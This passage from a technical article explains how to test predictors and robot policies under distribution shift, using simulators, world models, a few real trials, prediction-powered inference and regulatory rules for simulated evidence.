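In the marker example, the hospital's doctors would know about the treatment and could tell the tester. If r is the future rate of illness among marked patients, the predictor's accuracy will be 0.9r + 0.08. Suppose trials of the treatment suggest that r will be between 30% and 50%. The tester would then forecast an accuracy between 35% and 53%, instead of the misleading 80%. This forecast takes the illness rate among unmarked patients from the old records and the rest of its information from the doctors.

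Experts can also say whether a relation is likely to hold. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues point out in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) that doctors may know that the risk of a heart condition at a given age is the same in two countries. A tester who has some patients' ages and diagnoses from the new country can check this without heart recordings by counting the diagnoses in each age group.

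Mistaken causal assumptions can make a predictor worse. Blaas and colleagues show that if age helps to cause a disease, and both affect a test result, then the relation learned by a predictor that uses age and the test result still holds when the population gets older. But if age and disease are linked only through some other factor, and that link changes, adding age can make the predictor less robust.

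Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels alone can't determine how a picture would have looked if one feature had been different. Even knowing which features cause which others doesn't guarantee a correct edit. Their method has the weaker goal of preserving the features that the user names as important. An expert can therefore use causal knowledge to rule out some wrong edits, but can't certify that a remaining edit is right.

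### What a few labelled cases can repair

In the marker example, 25 labelled patients from after the change would be more useful than any number of old records. The predictor would be right for about 20 of them if the relation had held, and about 11 if the treatment had worked. A tester who concluded that the relation had held if at least 16 predictions were correct, and that the treatment had worked otherwise, would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case.

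The labels can also help to explain a drop. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new populations on the inputs that both contain. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of input x, they define a shared distribution S with frequencies proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). With r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the predictor's error on input x before and after the change, the increase in error is

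(E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

From left to right, the terms measure the effects of harder but familiar cases, a changed relation, and cases that used to be rare or absent. For the marker example they are 0, 32 and 4 points. The 4 points arise because the new population has even more marked patients than the shared distribution does. Without the treatment, these extra patients would not have hurt the model's performance, so the division among the terms is partly a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues used this method to produce their figures for tabular data.

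Labelled cases collected after a change can't be used in a forecast made before it, unless another hospital has already adopted the treatment. They may also arrive late, as they did for the retailer. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a sample of 25 patients has a 60% chance of including no one with the disease.

### What other simulators and larger models can repair

A physics simulator can make a bottle heavier by changing one number, so it can test hidden conditions that a video generator can't represent. But someone has to know that mass matters and choose realistic values for it. Physics simulators also can't predict how doctors will use a new treatment or how shoppers will respond to a promotion.

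Large pretrained generators are the most natural way to address unseen conditions and shared blind spots, because they have learned from far more images than most predictors have. A driving company can use them to simulate a tornado even if its cars have never encountered one. But the generator may have learned about tornadoes from news footage filmed at a distance, so its simulated view from a car could be wrong in ways that nobody can easily check. The generator also can't have learned the effect of a treatment that didn't exist when its training ended.

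One study suggests that a language model's broad knowledge can help when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, but not reliably. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote census records out as sentences, used a language model to turn each record into an embedding, and trained small neural networks on the embeddings. They trained each network in one American state and tested it in another, covering 7,650 pairs of states across three prediction tasks. Among the pairs where one method was clearly best, these networks beat every method that used the original table in 85% of pairs for predicting income, 78% for predicting whether people had moved house, and only 45% for predicting public health insurance.

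Training the networks further on 32 labelled people from the new state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. For public health insurance, the extra training improved performance by an average of 5.4 percentage points in the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 across all pairs. Even for the networks without this training, settings were chosen using 32 labelled people from the new state, so the study doesn't show how well a language model's knowledge works with no new labels. The study also tested predictors, and a generator may not benefit in the same way.

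### A worse predictor or a harder task

Accuracy can drop because the task has become harder, as well as because the predictor is out of date. In the marker example, accuracy fell from 80% to 44%. Once the treatment arrives, most marked patients are healthy, and so are most unmarked ones. The best a predictor can do with the marker alone is to label everyone "healthy", which is right 62% of the time. So 18 of the 36 lost points come from the harder task, and no retraining on the same input could recover them. The other 18 are lost because the predictor still follows the old rule.

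Liu and colleagues measure this comparison as *relative regret*, which is the predictor's error in the new conditions divided by the lowest error achievable there, minus one. Here it is 0.56/0.38 − 1, or 47%. In five widely used tabular datasets, including Adult, they found little relative regret when they trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest. Predicting well across those groups is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict well after a shift that changes the best prediction rule.

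Blaas and colleagues separated the two effects in simulated patients by comparing each predictor with an ideal one built for the new population. A high test result suggested disease in one group of patients but health in the other. A predictor that used only the test result fell further behind its ideal counterpart as the mix of groups changed, and did worse than random guessing when the second group made up more than 80% of patients. A predictor that also used the group matched its ideal counterpart throughout. Its accuracy still varied, because the disease was easier to detect in the second group. The study's settings imply that its accuracy would fall from about 93% to about 90% if the second group shrank from 40% of patients to 10%. Someone who saw only that fall might try to repair a predictor that was already as good as possible.

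The comparison is harder with real patients. Blaas and colleagues also tested classifiers on a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to 90%. The classifiers then did worse on most diagnoses. To find out why, the researchers would have needed to train comparison classifiers on similarly old populations, but that would have left only about 3,500 recordings for training, too few for their network. The drop could therefore mean that the classifiers suit older patients badly, or that older patients' hearts are harder to diagnose.

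A tester can use a generator to produce as many labelled training cases from the changed conditions as the comparison needs. But if the generator blurs the signs of disease in older patients, the task will look harder than it is, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the predictor can't be improved.

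## Turning simulated results into a decision

A simulated test that is too inaccurate for one decision may be good enough for another. For example, the overly optimistic simulation in the first section ranked four models perfectly but got every score wrong.

| Decision | What the simulation must get right | Check against real results |
|---|---|---|
| Which predictor to use | Order of the predictors | Rank agreement across predictors |
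| What data to collect | Order of the conditions | Rank agreement across conditions |
| Where to forbid use | The point at which success turns into failure | Closely spaced conditions on both sides of that point |
| What success rate to state | The absolute value | Mean absolute error, or a correction from real trials |

### Choosing a predictor or what data to collect

A simulator that ranks one group of predictors accurately may not do so for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or benefits from a flaw in the simulation. For example, if generated objects stick to any gripper that touches them, a clumsy policy may score higher than a careful one. The eight policies in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*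 were all variants of one model, so the simulator's accurate ranking of them is weaker evidence that it can rank policies of a different design.

Real trials are a slow way to tell similar policies apart. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that with 20 trials per policy, a common number in robotics, even an 18-point lead leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy is worse. A sensible compromise is to discard the clearly bad policies in simulation and use real trials to compare the few that remain.

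Choosing what data to collect is the least demanding use of simulated results, because a mistake wastes only some collection time. This would have been true of the extra grasps that RoboART's forecasts suggested. But a condition with a higher score can be the better choice if it comes up more often. Suppose a robot succeeds 40% of the time in a condition that makes up 1% of its work, and 70% of the time in one that makes up 30%. In 1,000 jobs, it will fail about 6 times in the first condition and 90 times in the second.

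### Setting limits on use

A simulation can rank every condition correctly and still put a limit in the wrong place. Suppose a company allows its robot to pick up objects only at distances where it succeeds at least 80% of the time. These success rates are invented:

| Distance of the object | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 96% | 92% |
| 44 cm | 95% | 90% |
| 48 cm | 94% | 87% |
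| 52 cm | 40% | 84% |
| 56 cm | 10% | 60% |

The simulation would set the limit at 52 cm, where the real robot fails in 60% of its attempts. The simulation has perfect order accuracy, but it predicts a drop of 3 points between 48 and 52 cm when the real drop is 54. WorldFailBench found errors of about this size in all seven world models it tested, so a simulated limit is better used as a starting point for real trials than as a limit for customers.

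Here, 20 real trials at 52 cm would almost certainly reveal the problem. Confirming that 48 cm is safe is harder. *Physical AI* calculates from a two-sided 95% interval that even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is probably above 83%. The survey adds that robot trials may not be independent, for instance when they share an operator or a setup, and they then provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

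### Stating a success rate

Absolute accuracy is the hardest requirement to meet. In Li and colleagues' test, DreamTrue's prediction of the overall success rate was off by 0.4 percentage points, but its predictions for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty were off by 7.1 points on average. The rank correlation was 0.94, so the results are better suited to ranking the combinations than to stating a success rate for any one of them. Each combination had only 10 runs, so a single run changes its success rate by 10 points, which is more than the average error.

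Only real trials can provide an accurate rate, but it takes many of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that a margin of 10 points either way requires about 100 real trials. A company that wanted this margin in each of twelve lighting and table conditions would need about 1,200.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester can instead use a small number of real trials to measure the simulation's average error, and subtract that error from a large number of simulated trials. Some of the simulated trials need a real partner, which is a trial of the same policy with the same object in the same position. Let f be a simulated result and y a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. With N simulated trials and n separate pairs, the estimate is

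(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i),

the average simulated score plus the average amount by which real results exceed simulated ones.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 62% of the time in reality and 52% in simulation. Its estimated real success rate is 50% + (62% − 52%), or 60%. This is below the 62% measured in reality because the robot's simulated success rate was 2 points higher in the 50 paired scenes than in the other 1,000 trials.

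The precision of the estimate depends on how often the two members of a pair disagree. Each difference y − f is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error is

√(s_f²/N + s_d²/n),

where s_f² is the variance of the simulated results and s_d² is the variance of the differences. If 7 of the 50 pairs disagree, s_d² is 7/50 − 0.10², or 0.13, and the standard error is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.13/50), or about 0.053. The real trials alone would give √(0.62 × 0.38/50), or 0.069.

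| | 7 pairs disagree | 21 pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 25 | 18 |
| Success only in reality | 6 | 13 |
| Success only in simulation | 1 | 8 |
| Failure in both | 18 | 11 |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 60% |
| Standard error | 0.053 | 0.092 |
| Standard error from real trials alone | 0.069 | 0.069 |

With 7 disagreements, the 50 pairs give an estimate about as precise as 83 real trials would without a simulation. With 21 disagreements, the correction is so noisy that the tester would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulation, even though the simulation's average error is 10 points in both cases. In this example, the simulation helps if 11 or fewer pairs disagree.

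Running more simulations hardly helps. A million simulated trials would reduce the standard error in the first case from 0.053 to only 0.051, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

### Savings on a real robot

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They used a physics simulator instead of generated video. Their method, SureSim, is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easy to produce. It uses a confidence interval whose guarantee holds even for small samples, instead of the standard error above.

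They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The robot got partial credit, such as half a point for picking up an object without completing the task. For one policy, trained only on moving a tomato, each object's real score was the average of five attempts from different positions, and its simulated score was the average of 100 attempts from nearby positions. Averaging matters because the result of a single attempt depends partly on luck, which can make the real and simulated scores disagree.

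With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the average width of a 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. SureSim needed more than a quarter fewer real trials to reach the same width. For a second policy, π0, a general-purpose model trained further on seven objects, it needed over 20% fewer. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for π0.

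When the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions in the π0 tests, the correlation fell to −0.05, and none of the combined methods beat the real trials alone. The simulation had evidently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A simulator that saved real trials in one study therefore may not save them in the next, even with the same robot and policy.

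The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had to take the extra objects from a different collection, and removed those with no counterpart among the real objects. Removing them makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't ensure that it holds.

They leave generated video to future work, but earlier tests of world models give some idea of what to expect. In Li and colleagues' 240 runs, DreamTrue's video showed the wrong outcome in 23 and Ctrl-World's in 39. The variance of the difference between simulated and true outcomes is therefore about 0.10 for DreamTrue and 0.16 for Ctrl-World, compared with 0.24 for the true outcomes alone, so both would have improved the estimate. Agreement with a real robot would probably be lower, especially if the policy had to react to the generated images.

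Simulation can reduce the amount of real data needed much further when it closely follows reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) combined real drives with reconstructions of the same drives in a simulator. For one measure, the closest distance to another road user at intersections, 138 paired drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. The correlation between real and simulated values was unusually high, at 0.995, partly because the simulator was reconstructing drives that had already happened, which is easier than generating a new condition.

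The statistical method in that study also calls for caution. Badithela and colleagues tested the same type of interval and found that, as they added simulated trials, it could miss the true value more often than it should.

### Giving the simulation less weight

A tester doesn't have to choose between using the simulation fully and ignoring it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

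ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n),

where ȳ is the average real score, f̄_N the average over the N simulated trials, and f̄_n the average over the simulated halves of the pairs. Setting λ to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 leaves only the real trials. The best weight is larger when real and simulated results vary together more closely.

In the worked example, the best weight is 0.68 with 7 disagreements and 0.14 with 21. If the tester knew these weights, the standard errors would be 0.048 and 0.068, and even the poor simulation would do no harm. In practice, the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same 50 pairs.

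Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that their method always improves on using the real data alone holds only when there are many real results, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.24 for 20. They also found that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make it too narrow. Using half the pairs for each step avoids this, but raises the required correlation to 0.21 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 20.

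Success-or-failure outcomes aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to the example. With 7 disagreements, the correlation is 0.73, which is comfortably high enough. With 21, it is 0.16, and the weighted estimate could easily be worse than one from the real trials alone.

### The conditions that the correction covers

The correction applies to the average over the conditions the pairs come from, no matter how the tester weights the simulation. If all 50 pairs come from a room with white light, they don't measure the simulation's error under blue light. If half come from white light and half from blue, the corrected average may be right even though the forecast is too high for blue light and too low for white.

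So the tester has to create the changed condition, at least on a small scale, before the change happens. That is easy to do with a blue lamp but impossible with a treatment that no hospital has used. For a new scanner, the tester would pair a patient's real scan from the new machine with a counterfactual image made from the same patient's scan on the old one. A few volunteers might agree to have both scans, although the second would expose them to extra radiation if the scanner uses X-rays.

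### A small drop isn't enough

A predictor can lose very little accuracy after a shift because its accuracy was already low. For example, a classifier that guesses at random is no less accurate in snow than in sunshine.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) deals with this by comparing each predictor of road users' paths with two references. The study uses about 45,000 recorded driving scenes and generates no data. It divides the scenes so that a particular kind, such as those with unusual road layouts or those most relevant to safety, appears in the test but not in training.

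The *quality* score compares the predictor with a naive one that knows only the past movement of the recording car and has no map or information about other road users. The *stability* score compares the predictor with a copy of itself trained and tested on an ordinary random split. In both cases, the researchers divide the reference's error by the predictor's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the predictor did better than the reference. They calculate one ratio for familiar scenes and one for the scenes held out of training, then combine them as

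√(ρ_familiar · ρ_held-out),

and average the result over five measures of error. Averaged over the three kinds of shift, the scores are:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The predictors' rankings by stability and by accuracy are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.8. The naive predictor is the most stable and by far the least accurate. When the road layout changed, its final-position error (for the best of six forecasts) fell from 8.0 to 7.7 metres, while Wayformer's rose from 2.7 to 2.9 metres. A buyer who compared only these changes would choose the naive predictor, even though its error is more than twice Wayformer's.

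A combined quality score can mislead too. In the scenes most relevant to safety, 6.6% of Wayformer's forecasts came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path, compared with 5.3% for the naive predictor and 3.2% for AutoBot. AutoBot's rate was still the lowest, even though it rose the most from its level in familiar scenes, by 45%. AutoBot is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid forecasts that run into other road users, despite its poor stability score.

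The small differences in stability may not mean much. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once for each kind of shift, so some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 could come from the random seed. The scores also mix familiar scenes with held-out ones, so a team that already knows the change is coming should look at the held-out errors directly.

The same comparisons work with generated data. A tester can run a very simple predictor on the same altered cases and check whether the predictor under test still beats it and still meets the accuracy the job requires.

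### What a report should contain

Other people can judge a simulated result only if they know what the tester assumed and discarded. Here is an invented report on a warehouse robot, using the figures from the worked example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Predictor | The exact version due for installation, choosing a new movement once a second |
| Change assumed | Blue lamps; objects, table and cameras stay the same |
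| Generator and its training data | Version 3 of a video world model, trained on 2025 recordings from this warehouse, none under blue lamps |
| Rejected samples | 140 of 1,140 videos, because objects appeared or vanished |
| Unshifted generated data | 71% success, compared with 75% in real trials under the old lamps |
| Shifted generated data | 50% success in 1,000 videos |
| Real checks | 50 pairs under a blue lamp, with 62% success in reality and 52% in simulation; 7 pairs disagreed |
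| Forecast and uncertainty | 60%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70% |

Readers can see from the entry on training data that the generator had no examples of the new condition. The entry should also list any overlap with the predictor's training data, because overlap may give both models the same weaknesses.

The number of rejected videos matters because the rejected scenes may be unusually hard, as they were when CLIP filtered pictures of snow. A few real trials in those scenes would show whether they are.

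Duan and colleagues advise reporting both average and worst-case results from tests under simulated shifts. The average alone could hide a condition in which the predictor always fails, and the worst case alone could make a good predictor look useless. If the tester searched many conditions to find the worst one, the report should also give the number searched and the result on new samples.

The report should also include small technical details, such as how often the robot acts and how many past images it receives. *Physical AI* points out that changing either one changes the system under test. A forecast for a robot that chooses a movement once a second may not apply after an update makes it choose five times a second.

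### What vehicle regulators require

European law already has rules for simulated evidence about automated driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* includes principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools used to validate a driving system, and requires documentation for the assessment. According to its introduction, authorities need criteria for judging results from such tools. A UN regulation on systems that assist a human driver has an annex with similar provisions.

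The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers vehicle approval in general, requires manufacturers that use virtual tests to document their data and tools and to give the organisation that carries out the tests access to the software. If a manufacturer changes the model or software in a way likely to invalidate the validation report, it must tell the approval authority, which may require a new validation. If authorities apply the same principle to world models, a manufacturer that retrains one could have to compare it with real drives again.

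The United Nations has drawn up wider rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. One of the texts, a draft UN Regulation, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

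According to meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. A simulated success rate would therefore be one piece of evidence in that argument, and the manufacturer would have to explain why the rate is believable. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of an earlier draft, says regulators could also ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

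Authorities may run their own simulated tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), such tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. A manufacturer using a world model as evidence about flooded roads would presumably have to show that the model simulates floods accurately, which is difficult without recordings of real floods.
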